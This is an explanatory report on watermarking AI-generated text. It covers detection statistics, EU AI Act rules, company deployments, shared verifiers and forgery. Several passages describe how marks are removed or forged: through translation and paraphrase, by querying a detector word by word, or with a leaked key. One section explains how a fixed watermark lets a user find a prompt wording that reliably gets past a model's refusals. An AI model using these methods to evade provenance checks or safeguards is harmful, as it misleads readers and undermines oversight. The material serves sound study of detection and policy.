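The formula also assumes that ε is the same throughout the text. Adding text raises the score only if the new text carries some of the watermark. For example, a 200-token passage with an ε of 0.5 scores about 4.1. If an editor adds 200 tokens of their own, the score of the whole drops to 2.9, even though the generated part is unchanged.

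### Marked passages inside longer documents

People often paste a generated paragraph into something they wrote themselves. Kirchenbauer and colleagues simulated this by inserting watermarked text into human-written documents. When 150 of a passage's 600 tokens were watermarked, the AUC was above 0.95. If detection scores follow bell curves, an AUC of exactly 0.95 would mean detecting half of such documents at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

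A windowed test looks for the marked part of a document instead of averaging over the whole. The study's version, WinMax, computes z for every continuous span of tokens and reports the highest value. Suppose a document of 1,500 tokens contains one generated passage of 150 tokens, of which 45 percent are green. The z is 5.7 for the passage alone but only 1.8 for the whole document, because the human text adds chance variation and no signal.

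A document of 1,500 tokens contains more than a million spans, and in unmarked text some of them will score high by luck. Searching them all with the threshold of 4 that suits a single test would therefore produce many false alarms. The crudest correction divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of spans. For an overall rate of 1 percent, this raises the threshold to about 5.6, which the passage in the example narrowly exceeds. The correction is stricter than necessary because most spans overlap. A tester can set a more accurate threshold by running the same search on many documents known to be unmarked.

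A windowed test works badly when the marked text is in several short pieces. In one of the study's settings, 10 percent of the text is marked and split across three places, so a 1,000-token document contains three marked passages of about 33 tokens each. If 45 percent of the tokens in these passages are green, each passage alone has a z of 2.7 and the whole document has a z of 1.5, neither of which is convincing evidence. A writer who borrows an occasional sentence from a chatbot produces this pattern without trying to hide anything.

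Segmentation extends the search to several passages and estimates where each begins and ends. One way is to keep a running total that rises by 0.59 at every green token and falls by 0.31 at every red one. On average, the total falls by about 0.09 per token in human text, where a quarter of the tokens are green, and rises by about as much in a passage with 45 percent green tokens. A sustained rise therefore indicates a watermarked passage. Because the mix of green and red tokens varies by chance, an estimated boundary can easily be off by a couple of dozen tokens.

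Segmentation would let a filter remove a generated paragraph and keep the rest of the page, but segmentation can't show whether the model wrote the paragraph or only polished it.

### Better detectors

Some of the loss after editing comes from how the detector combines its evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyzed this mathematically for textGrain. In their model, editing leaves the watermark intact at some fraction of positions and removes it from the rest. They ask how small that fraction can get, as the text grows longer, before no test can tell marked from unmarked text.

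How much of a watermark survives ordinary editing depends on how much choice the model had. If the model had plenty of choice throughout a text of n tokens, the surviving fraction can shrink to roughly 1/√n, which is 1 percent for 10,000 tokens. This holds for both textGrain and Gumbel-max sampling.

When the model has less choice of tokens, the two schemes differ in how much of the text must survive editing. If the most likely token has a probability of about 90 percent at every step, about 10 percent of the positions must survive for textGrain and about 3 percent for Gumbel-max. These figures leave out constant factors, which the theory doesn't fix.

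textGrain's signal is weaker than that of Gumbel-max sampling because its key only makes some groups of words more likely, whereas the key in Gumbel-max sampling decides the word. In an example from 机器之心, the scheme sorts six words that could follow "The morning was" into three groups with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The key selects one of a limited number of patterns, which here changes the probabilities to 4, 69 and 27 percent. The software then draws "cold" from the second group.

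Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a scheme that gives up the same amount of entropy as textGrain but remains detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't, so leaving some of the choice to chance isn't what makes textGrain so hard to detect. They attribute the difference to the limited number of patterns.

They also find that the detector proposed in OpenAI's technical report, which adds up a score for each token, can be improved. When a fixed share of the watermark survives, the detector's risk of missing a marked text falls as the text gets longer, but more slowly than it would with the best possible test. They propose a test that achieves the best rate without knowing how much of the text has been edited. The proof concerns very long texts, so it doesn't show how much a better test would raise the 17 percent that OpenAI measured at 400 tokens.

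*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on December 2, 2026, describes a new watermark and a new detector. The detector found more of the text marked with another scheme, TextSeal, than TextSeal's own detector did, which is practical evidence that detection depends on the detector as well as the watermark. For its own watermark, Mistral reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent on texts of 256 tokens at a target false positive rate of 0.1 percent, higher than for textGrain and SynthID-Text at a similar reduction in the variety of answers.

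OpenAI told customers that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it had tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company's scheme did well in that company's own comparison. Mistral's rates are for unedited text, so a scheme that leads on them may not lead after editing.

### Translation

Translation replaces nearly every token, so it should remove a watermark that depends on particular tokens and their neighbors. Names and numbers may stay the same, but the words before them change, and the detector uses each token together with the ones before it. A long name could preserve a few complete runs of tokens, but they would carry little signal.

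The watermark that OpenAI developed before textGrain, and never released, survived some edits better than others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), the company said that its detector coped well with minor changes such as paraphrasing. It struggled with translation, with rewriting by another AI model, and with text where someone had inserted special characters between words and then removed them. OpenAI called getting around the detector "trivial". 樊 lists translation, rewriting and cutting among the changes that can cause textGrain's detector to miss a watermark.

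Translation can damage a watermark whether or not anyone means to remove it. A news agency that translates a generated report once for its readers may do as much damage as a student who translates an essay into another language and back to escape detection.

If the translator is a watermarked model, its mark replaces the old one, and a tester can no longer trace the text to the model that wrote the original. The new watermark may also be weaker in some languages than in others. Li told 樊 that developers can't use textGrain's English settings unchanged for Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and statistical patterns. They would have to retune the entropy budget, which limits the key's influence.

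A watermark in the meaning or structure of a text might survive translation, since a good translation preserves both. Li proposes research into such watermarks and into combining the watermark test with other statistical signs of generated text, but expects considerable technical difficulties with both.

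## Who marks generated text, and who can read the marks?

A detector can find a watermark only if whoever ran the model put one in the text, and the tester needs the key or the help of someone who has it. Coverage is the share of all generated text that carries a watermark the tester can read. Before August 2026, Google marked its chatbot's text but Anthropic and OpenAI didn't. The EU AI Act has since pushed both companies to start, but none of the three lets the general public test a text.

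### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the Act places two duties on providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They must mark the output in a machine-readable format, and they must make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Because these duties are separate, a watermark that only its maker could test for would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

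A provider is a company that puts a system on the market under its own name, including one that modifies another firm's system and offers it under its own brand. Providers outside the EU have the same duties when people in the EU use their systems' output, though not if the output only turns up there unexpectedly. Social networks and web hosts that only pass on other people's text have no duty to mark it, but the European Commission encourages them in its guidelines to leave existing marks in place. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the law.

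Systems that help with standard editing are exempt, as are systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. Systems authorized by law to detect and prosecute crime are also exempt.

The EU AI Act's editing exemption fits a spelling checker better than a chatbot, which may correct one essay and write the next. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also covers text the model has only proofread. The exemption doesn't stop a company from marking such text voluntarily. In practice, this adds little marking, because a handful of corrected words carries almost no watermark.

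Visible labels come under a different rule, Article 50(4). Organizations that publish generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it was generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news site that meets these conditions can run an unlabeled article written entirely by a model, as Stan notes, though the text would still contain the watermark.

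The technical details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission released in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the law. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. According to Search Engine Journal, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the section on machine-readable marks.

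The Code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Logging a model's output is optional, as is fingerprinting, which stores a compact code for each output so that someone can match it later. The first draft required both "where necessary".

The 200-token limit makes statistical sense, since OpenAI's detector already misses about a fifth of unedited psychology passages of that length. The limit also exempts most social media posts, product reviews and short emails. Many of these may still carry a mark, because the software marks one token at a time and has to start before anyone knows how long the answer will be.

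Systems launched on or after August 2, 2026, had to mark their output from the first day, while those already on the EU market had until December 2. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, attributes the four-month extension to an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and notes that most of the chatbots people used that summer qualified for it. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that the rules don't cover content generated before August 2. Several years of output from ChatGPT and Claude will therefore stay on the web without a watermark.

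### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did

The three companies had made these arrangements by the December deadline:

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text with its own key | textGrain |
| Start | 2024 | August 2026 for new models, with older ones added later | October 2026 |
| Marked by default | Gemini's text | All text from supported models, worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU |
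| Text from outside developers' products | Free code for marking other models | Marked, including through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Marked only if the developer switches it on |
| Access to the text detector | Waitlist for journalists, researchers and media professionals | Private preview for eligible organizations | Case-by-case approval of researchers and expert organizations |

Anthropic applied watermarks most broadly. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Anthropic marks text everywhere because, as it explained in August, it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

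OpenAI was late to watermark text. It endorsed the Code in June in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), which described marks only for images. It extended watermarking to audio at the end of July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and announced textGrain on October 5. Rijo reports that the EU rollout would take several weeks and that OpenAI didn't name the models or the criteria that make output "eligible".

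Because of the regional limit, if two people ask ChatGPT the same question, one in Paris and one in New York, only the person in Paris gets a marked answer, though both may post their answers on the same website. Developers outside Europe who build products on OpenAI's models will mostly have no reason to turn the watermark on. But a European company that sells its own chatbot has to meet the law's requirements itself, because it is the chatbot's provider.

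Anthropic opened its detector to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and civil society groups in the EU. Selected companies can also use it to check their own Claude output for marks. The public has no access, but adversarial uses are possible from the start because police and schools can use the detector. Rival AI companies, which would need it to remove Claude's text from their training data, are not on the list.

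OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark and does not reveal the user's identity or the conversation. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, says a newsroom might qualify for access. Google opened its SynthID Detector in May 2025, but the blogger mvidmar objects that the supposedly public portal still has a waitlist.

Scott Aaronson, who designed OpenAI's first watermark, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* on the day of the deadline. Ball calls the arrangement "Machine-Only Transparency" because a company can fully comply with Article 50(2) while the person reading the text learns nothing from the mark.

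### Why companies held back

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it marked any of ChatGPT's answers. Internal documents described it as "99.9% effective", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Search Engine Journal. That figure is hard to interpret without the length of the texts and the false positive rate, and rewording the text with another model could defeat the watermark. Customer resistance was the other obstacle, since many people in OpenAI's 2023 survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it were watermarked.

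A company that marks its text when other companies don't takes this risk mainly for the benefit of readers, researchers and rival developers, who gain from knowing which text is generated. The one clear benefit to the company is that it can recognize its own models' output when it collects training data.

A rule that applies to every provider removes much of the disadvantage of watermarking, because a customer in the EU can no longer avoid the watermark by switching to another large company. Outside the EU, providers still have an incentive not to watermark. OpenAI's decision to leave the watermark off by default there fits this pattern, although the company says it wants room to learn from real-world use.

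### Does a watermark make the answers worse?

The largest test found no sign that marking makes text worse, which would have given companies a better reason to hold back. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google compared marked and unmarked answers across close to 20 million live Gemini responses. Users gave thumbs up and thumbs down to both at about the same rates. The test used the setting that preserves the model's probabilities on average. Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. In its own tests, Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

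Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor test of safety, however. If one request in 10,000 asked for something harmful, only 2,000 of 20 million responses would be to such requests, too few to noticeably change the overall rating. Users also have no reason to complain when the model gives them help it should have refused.

Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested safety by applying the green list and Gumbel-max sampling to four models trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The watermark sometimes made a model more willing to comply with unsafe requests and sometimes made it so cautious that it became less helpful. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reported a similar warning from researchers in September 2026.

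The green list could change how often a model refuses requests. Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses or complies, and the model would refuse with a probability of 95 percent. If δ is 2, the chance of a refusal drops to 72 percent when the refusing token is red and the complying token is green, and rises to 99.3 percent when the colors are reversed.

Gumbel-max sampling doesn't change the average refusal rate, but it can still help someone trying to get past the safeguards. Identical prompts tend to get identical answers, so the model now either always or never refuses a request that it would otherwise refuse 95 times in 100, depending on the exact wording. Across many wordings, it still refuses 95 percent of requests, but a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it as often as they like.

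Verma and colleagues found that generating two to four marked answers and letting a separate model choose the best restored the original level of safety and helpfulness, but took several times as much computation. Their experiments didn't cover tournament sampling, and Google's ratings didn't isolate harmful requests, so the effect of the watermarks now in Gemini and Claude on refusals is still unknown. There is strong evidence that SynthID-Text does no noticeable harm to ordinary answers.

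### Open-weight models and other unmarked text

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules but not from Article 50. Article 50 is hard to enforce for these models, however, because the software that draws the tokens adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model chooses that software.

A host can comply at little cost. Google released the code for SynthID-Text in October 2024, and it is now part of Transformers, a popular library for running open models. A company that offers such a model to Europeans under its own name is a provider and has to mark the output. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the watermark off, and the Act doesn't regulate purely personal, non-professional use.

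Companies that serve no one in the EU have no duty under the Act either. A large amount of generated text is left unmarked, including theirs, text from before the deadline, ChatGPT's answers outside Europe and the output of most products built on OpenAI's models. Coverage depends on how much text each source produces and where it ends up, so the list of companies that signed the Code is a poor guide to it.

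### Testing a text of unknown origin

Even marked text is hard to recognize without knowing which model to suspect. Anthropic states that its key can't show whether another company's AI wrote a text, even if that company also uses watermarks, so a negative result applies to only one provider.

Suppose people wrote half the pages in a collection, and five companies' models wrote the other half in equal parts. Each company's detector finds 90 percent of that company's text, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. If one detector finds nothing on a page, the chance that a model wrote the page falls only from 50 to 45 percent. If all five find nothing, it falls to about 9 percent.

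Open models multiply the number of detectors needed to check a text. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek's, and each mark its output with a different key. Someone checking a social media post for a watermark would have to query a hundred separate systems.

Running a hundred tests on each text also produces many false alarms. If each test has a false positive rate of 1 percent and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one flags a human text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. To bring the overall rate back to 1 percent, each test needs a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent. If scores follow bell curves, a detector then needs about 1.8 times as much text to find 95 percent of marked passages as it would at 1 percent.

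With today's methods, a detector needs the right tokenizer to read a model's watermark, even if every company uses the same watermark and key. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens and identifies each one by a number. The green list, SynthID-Text and similar schemes work on these numbers, which vary because different models have different tokenizers. One model's tokenizer treats "watermark" as a single token, while another splits it into "wat", "erm" and "ark". Three others split it into "water" and "mark" but give the two pieces different numbers. A detector with the wrong tokenizer feeds the wrong numbers into the hash and cannot detect the watermark.

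These examples come from Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, who measured how much the mismatch reduces detection. They marked text with one tokenizer, read it with another, and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of human texts. The detection rate on web text fell from 99.6 to 1.5 percent for the green list and from 100 to 0.6 percent for SynthID-Text, which is about what chance would produce.

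Trying several tokenizers in turn raises the problem of repeated tests again. When Wang and Li searched with six tokenizers, the false positive rate for SynthID-Text rose from 1 to 5.8 percent, almost exactly what six independent tests would produce. The search also fails if the right tokenizer isn't among the candidates, and an outsider can't include one that a company keeps private.

Some research watermarks work on the meaning of whole sentences instead of on tokens. The software writes several versions of a sentence, a second model represents the meaning of each as numbers, and the software keeps a version whose numbers fall in a region that the key selects. The tester then needs the same second model to detect the watermark. With a different one, the detection rates of four such schemes dropped from 92–100 percent to 4–9 percent.

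### Marking bytes instead of tokens

Wang and Li's own scheme puts the watermark into the text's bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store any model's output. Under the UTF-8 standard, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Anyone can recover the bytes from a published text without knowing which model wrote it.

To write the next token, the software does the following:

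1. It goes through the bytes of each candidate token in order. For every byte, it hashes the shared key, the last few bytes before it and the byte itself, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
2. It averages these numbers to get the token's score.
3. It treats the highest-scoring fraction γ of the tokens like a green list, adding δ to their logits before the draw.

Suppose one model has "tea" as a single token, and its three bytes get the numbers 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The token's score is their average, 0.7. Another model might write the same word as "te" and "a". Its software scores the two pieces separately, but the finished text contains the same three bytes, so the detector assigns them the same three numbers if the preceding bytes also match.

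The detector averages the numbers over the whole text, counting each repeated combination of a byte and its context only once. If m combinations remain and their average is ū, the test statistic is

z = √(12m) × (ū − ½)

In unmarked text, ū is close to one half. The factor of 12 comes from the variance of a random number between 0 and 1, which is 1/12. In a passage of about 200 words with 1,000 distinct combinations, an average of 0.54 gives a z of 4.4. Unmarked text should reach a z that high by chance about 6 times in a million.

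The formula gives a threshold without any sample of human text, but it averages over all possible keys. If the companies share a bad key of the kind Dao and colleagues describe, the extra false alarms affect everyone's results.

In the experiments, several small open models continued web pages and Wikipedia articles and answered questions. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the one detector found between 99.3 and 99.6 percent of the marked texts. Wang and Li set the thresholds using human writing rather than the formula.

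In one test, three models wrote successive parts of the same text. Detectors that depend on a tokenizer found a signal only in the part written with that tokenizer, while ByteMark's signal stayed at the same level throughout. In another test, three programs applied ByteMark while rewriting marked texts, and the results remained detectable. A text could therefore stay detectable after a second company's chatbot reworded it, if that company also applied ByteMark.

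Scoring bytes takes little time. A model with three billion parameters produced 62.2 tokens per second with the watermark and 63.8 without it. SemStamp, a sentence-based scheme, generated 35 tokens for every one it kept and ran at less than 3 percent of normal speed.

Like the green list, ByteMark changes the model's probabilities, so the favorable results from the live Gemini test don't carry over to it. Wang and Li outline a variant with tournament sampling that might avoid this. The three models that took turns writing had at most three billion parameters, and detection may be harder with today's larger models.

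A tester also can't use a shared mark to identify which company's model wrote the text. That hardly matters for keeping generated text out of a training corpus, but a researcher comparing how far Gemini's and Claude's text has spread would need a second mark or separate keys.

### Shared verifiers and the risk of forgery

The law calls for "interoperable" marks. In a study for the European Commission (2026), this means a single approach to detection that works across providers and technologies. The study also assesses how easily people can check for a mark and interpret the result correctly, and how hard the mark is to learn and forge. These aims conflict because each additional person who can read a watermark might also help to forge it.

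Companies could give their keys or detectors to a central verifier, a single trusted body where anyone with access could send a text and get one answer. The verifier could correct for repeated tests and enforce the same rules for everyone. But it would see every text submitted, and a thief who broke in could take all the keys.

A decentralized verifier would leave each key with its owner, so no single theft could expose all the marks. A common service would send the text to every company's detector and combine the results. But an unpublished article or a confidential report would then go to dozens of companies, including competitors, and the result would be incomplete if one company responded slowly or refused to cooperate. With Hof's hundred hosts, the service would still run a hundred tests, so it would have to tighten every threshold to limit false positives.

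ByteMark would need only one test, but every participating company would have to hold the shared key to mark its text. One careless company or dishonest employee could leak the key, which Wang and Li acknowledge would expose every participant's watermark.

Someone with the key can forge the mark without using a model. In the passage with 1,000 combinations, the average has to rise from 0.50 to 0.54 to reach a z of 4.4. A forger who picks synonyms whose bytes average 0.7 needs to replace only a fifth of the text. The result could pass for the output of any participating company, whereas today a stolen key would let a forger imitate only one company's models.

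Access to a detector can help someone remove or forge a watermark even without the key. If the detector returns a score, a user can change one word at a time, keeping the changes that lower the score to remove a watermark or those that raise it to add one. A plain yes or no reveals much less, and limiting queries slows the process further. OpenAI's choice to report only whether it finds a watermark, and to approve users one by one, makes sense as protection against both removal and forgery. However, the approval requirement also excludes many people who don't want to do either.

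Forgery is a serious risk when a watermark is used to accuse someone, but a minor one in a survey of millions of web pages. For such a survey, a provider could also let researchers submit pages in large batches and tell them only how many the detector flagged, which is all the correction formula for measurement requires. If each batch contained thousands of unrelated pages, nobody could use the totals to accuse one author, and the totals would be of little help in removing a mark word by word. But a training filter needs a decision on every document, so developers would have to hold one another's keys or send enormous amounts of text to their competitors' detectors.

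## Can generated text be traced after it has spread?

Tracing generated text can mean estimating how much of a collection came from models, identifying the model that generated a particular passage, or identifying the person who used it. The watermarks now in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT can help estimate how much of a collection was generated. If a passage is long enough, they can also indicate which company's models generated it, but they don't identify the user.

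A match with Anthropic's key points to Claude as the model but doesn't identify the product used. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a law firm's note for attorneys, relays a warning that the legal tools Harvey and Legora run on Claude. A brief written with either tool could carry Claude's mark even if the lawyer never used Claude directly.

Anthropic states that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organization or a conversation. This follows from the design, because a company that marks everyone's text with the same key leaves the same kind of pattern in every user's text, so the pattern can't distinguish one user from another.

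### Watermarks that carry a message

A company could identify users by putting each user's number into the watermark. In one simple design, which extends the green list, the number is written in binary. At each position in the text, the hash picks one of the digits and splits the vocabulary into two halves. The software favors the first half if the digit is 0 and the second half if it is 1. The detector groups the tokens by which digit the hash picked and checks which half is more common in each group.

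Thirty binary digits give about 1.07 billion different numbers, enough for each of Gemini's billion users. But each digit can use only part of the text. Suppose that after some editing, 70 percent of the tokens still come from the favored half. A 600-token passage has 20 tokens for each digit, and the detector gets any given digit wrong about 3 percent of the time, so it reads all thirty correctly in only 37 percent of passages. With 1,800 tokens, it does so in 98 percent.

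A misread digit could incriminate an innocent person, because if nearly every number is assigned to a user, a wrong number will usually be another user's. The detector will also read a number from unmarked text unless it first checks whether the text has a watermark.

Shorter messages are more practical. Five binary digits can distinguish 32 models, and at 60 tokens per digit they need only 300 tokens. Such messages would also reveal much less about the user.

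A user number would let the company connect a leaked memo or an anonymous blog post to an account, and a court or a government could demand the account holder's name. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a similar danger in signed file metadata, using a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. She hasn't used AI, but her production software supports signed metadata and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it (Masnick, 2026).

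An identifying number in a text watermark would be harder to remove than metadata. But it would give everyone who values anonymity a reason to rewrite their text, including people who wouldn't mind a watermark that identifies only the model.

### Estimating the marked share of a collection

Estimates don't require the detector to be right about any particular text. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) compare the problem to randomized response, a survey technique from 1965. When people are asked whether they have ever used illegal drugs, their answers are partly random, so a "yes" doesn't prove anything about the person. Because the interviewer knows the odds of a random answer, they can still estimate how many people in the group have used drugs.

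The share of watermarked text in a collection can be estimated by correcting for the detector's errors. The estimate is the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 9 percent of a collection. The estimated marked share is (9 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 10 percent. With a sample of 10,000 independent texts, chance variation adds an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points either way.

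The same result is poor grounds for an accusation, because about one flag in ten is wrong. To reduce that to one in a thousand without missing more marked texts, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,000.

Even a low false positive rate produces many errors when someone tests a large volume of texts. OpenAI raised this problem in 2024 about its earlier watermark, according to The Decoder. Courts may also want to know how reliable the stated rate is. Under the Daubert standard, which US federal courts apply to expert evidence, judges consider a method's known or potential error rate, as Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*.

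Bad keys affect textGrain too. Dao and colleagues rebuilt its detector from OpenAI's technical report because the original isn't public. Their version's false positive rate averaged close to the intended 1 percent across keys, but it was well above that for some keys.

If the false-positive rate in the example were actually 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimate would fall only from 10.1 to 9.6 percent. The error matters more when marked text is rare. If the collection contained no marked text, the detector would flag 1.5 percent of it, and an analyst who assumed a rate of 1 percent would report that 0.6 percent was marked. On unmarked Python code, the same analyst would report that over 40 percent was marked, because the SynthID-Text detector in the same experiments flagged more than a third of those samples.

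### Why the estimate is a lower bound

If the false positive rate is right and nobody has forged marks, the estimate is a lower bound on the share of text that is generated, because editing reduces the detection rate by an unknown amount and many generated texts never had a mark that the tester could read. Dividing the marked share by the fraction of generated texts that have a readable mark corrects for the unmarked ones, but nobody knows that fraction for the public web.

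The next table shows how much the answer depends on these two unknowns. In every case the detector flags 9 percent of the collection and has a false positive rate of 1 percent:

| Detection rate after editing | Coverage 100% | Coverage 50% | Coverage 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 16% | 33% | 65% |
| 30% | 28% | 55% | Impossible |

The last combination would require a generated share of 110 percent, so an analyst could rule it out. All the others fit the same count of flags. A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from how people edit and which models they use.

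Trends have the same weakness. After OpenAI began to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU, a detector for its watermark would have found more marked pages each month even if people were publishing no more generated text than before. An analyst could mistake wider use of the watermark for growth in generated text.

### A watermark designed only for counting

Han and Hashimoto want to give users less reason to paraphrase generated text, so they designed their watermark, Red-Green Sequence, to leave too little evidence in any one text to identify it as generated.

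The scheme colors complete answers, not tokens. In its faster version, the software works as follows:

1. It has the model write a complete answer.
2. It hashes the answer with the key, which makes it green or red.
3. It returns every green answer.
4. It returns a red answer with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the watermark can reveal. With any key, each answer is between 1/e^ε and e^ε times as likely as it would be without the watermark. This property is called local differential privacy. SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max sampling don't have it, because they preserve the model's probabilities only on average over many keys. Any single key makes some texts far more likely than others, which is why a detector can find them.

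Suppose half of all possible answers are green and ε is 1. When the software generates a red answer, it has a 37 percent chance of returning it, so about 73.1 percent of marked answers are green, compared with 50 percent of other texts. If 10 percent of a collection is marked, 52.3 percent of the texts should be green. The correction formula recovers the 10 percent: (52.3 − 50) / (73.1 − 50) ≈ 0.10.

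The color of a single text is only weak evidence that it is marked. If one text in ten is marked, learning that a text is green raises the probability that it is marked from 10 to 14 percent. In the earlier example, a flag from the conventional detector raised it to 90 percent.

Han and Hashimoto report a mean squared error of 0.0019 on ordinary web text with ε at 1, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. With only 100 student-style essays and a looser ε of 2, the typical error was about 11 points, too large to be of much use if the true share is 10 percent. Such estimates need large collections of text like those on the web, and a classroom doesn't produce enough.

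The privacy guarantee applies to each text separately. Combining the colors of fifty unedited texts from the same person would typically multiply a tester's estimate of the odds that the person used the model by about 250.

The scheme also takes more computation. At ε = 1, the model writes about 1.5 answers for every one it returns. A chatbot also can't show an answer as it writes if the software may still discard it. Editing could be a bigger problem, because with an ordinary hash, changing a single word gives the text a new random color. The scheme would need a hash that ignores small changes.

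No company has adopted this design. It also fits poorly with the EU's requirement that output be detectable as generated, since its purpose is to prevent confident detection of any one text.

### Processing and authorship

A watermark shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but not who wrote the text. If a novelist has Claude translate her chapter, the translation is watermarked throughout, though the plot and characters are all hers. Another writer might ask Claude for a plot and tell the story in his own words, producing a chapter that has no watermark even though the main ideas came from the model.

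Heavy editing creates the same ambiguity. Anthropic notes that people can also modify marked text afterwards, take excerpts from it or combine it with other material.

Holland & Hart call the watermark a possible "audit tool, but not an authorship test." A court could use a match to ask whether a lawyer had followed the court's rules on disclosing AI use. The match wouldn't show who did the research or exercised legal judgment.

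The difference matters especially for people writing in a second language. The Decoder reports that OpenAI feared its earlier watermark could unfairly affect non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. Even if a detector correctly shows that these writers used the model, a reader would be wrong to take the watermark as proof that the model wrote the text for them.

A survey based on watermarks estimates the share of texts whose wording a watermarked model substantially shaped, but it can't distinguish texts that a model wrote from human texts that a model translated or polished.

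### Forged marks

A forged watermark makes a text appear to come from a model that didn't write it. Even without a stolen key or an open detector, a forger may be able to learn part of the watermark's pattern from many marked samples.

People can also create misleading marks without breaking the watermark. Someone can write a false accusation and ask a chatbot to rephrase it, so that the output carries the watermark even though the claim came from the user. Or they can take a genuine answer and insert "not" into its safety advice. One extra word hardly changes the score of a long passage, so the detector still finds the company's mark on advice that the model never gave.

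A match therefore can't show that a model made a particular claim. Once people know that watermarks can be forged, those who did use a model can also say that someone else planted the mark. Without other evidence, it may be hard to tell whether they are lying.

How much forged watermarks distort an estimate of the share of generated text depends on how many there are. In a collection of a million pages, someone would have to forge about 10,000 watermarks to raise the estimate by one percentage point. A coordinated spam campaign could do that, and the estimate would then no longer be a lower bound.

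Cryptographers have designed watermarks that contain a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the company can create it, using the matching private key. Outsiders therefore can't make new signatures, though they can still get a false claim signed by asking the model to rephrase it. The check also fails unless the signature survives almost intact, so ordinary editing is a greater problem for these watermarks.

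### Stored answers, style and word counts

If a company has kept a conversation, it can search its stored answers to find which model generated a text, and also the account and time, which today's watermarks can't identify. A promise that the watermark contains no user information therefore doesn't make a user anonymous to the company. The same records could help expose a forgery, because the company could check whether its model ever wrote the disputed sentence.

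The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes letting the public make such searches. AI companies would make their free models' answers, but not users' questions, available to search engines. A reader could highlight a passage and see whether the same words appeared in a chatbot's answer or elsewhere on the web. The memo estimates that 200 million weekly users would produce billions of conversations a year, a volume that existing search engines could handle.

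The memo acknowledges a set of answers might still reveal who asked for them. It suggests removing names and precise places and showing the answers in random order. It also considers including only users who agree, but that would leave many answers out of the search.

Searching for exact matches works on text that is too short or predictable for a watermark, although a match on a common sentence is weak evidence of its source. Exact matching fails once the text has been paraphrased or translated. A search by meaning could find some of these altered texts, but it would also return human-written texts that make the same point.

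Style-based detectors can test text generated before watermarking began, and some can tell models apart. Mikros describes a classifier that distinguished between programs written by closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97 percent accuracy. Such a classifier chooses among the models it was trained on, so it may attribute a new model's output to one of them.

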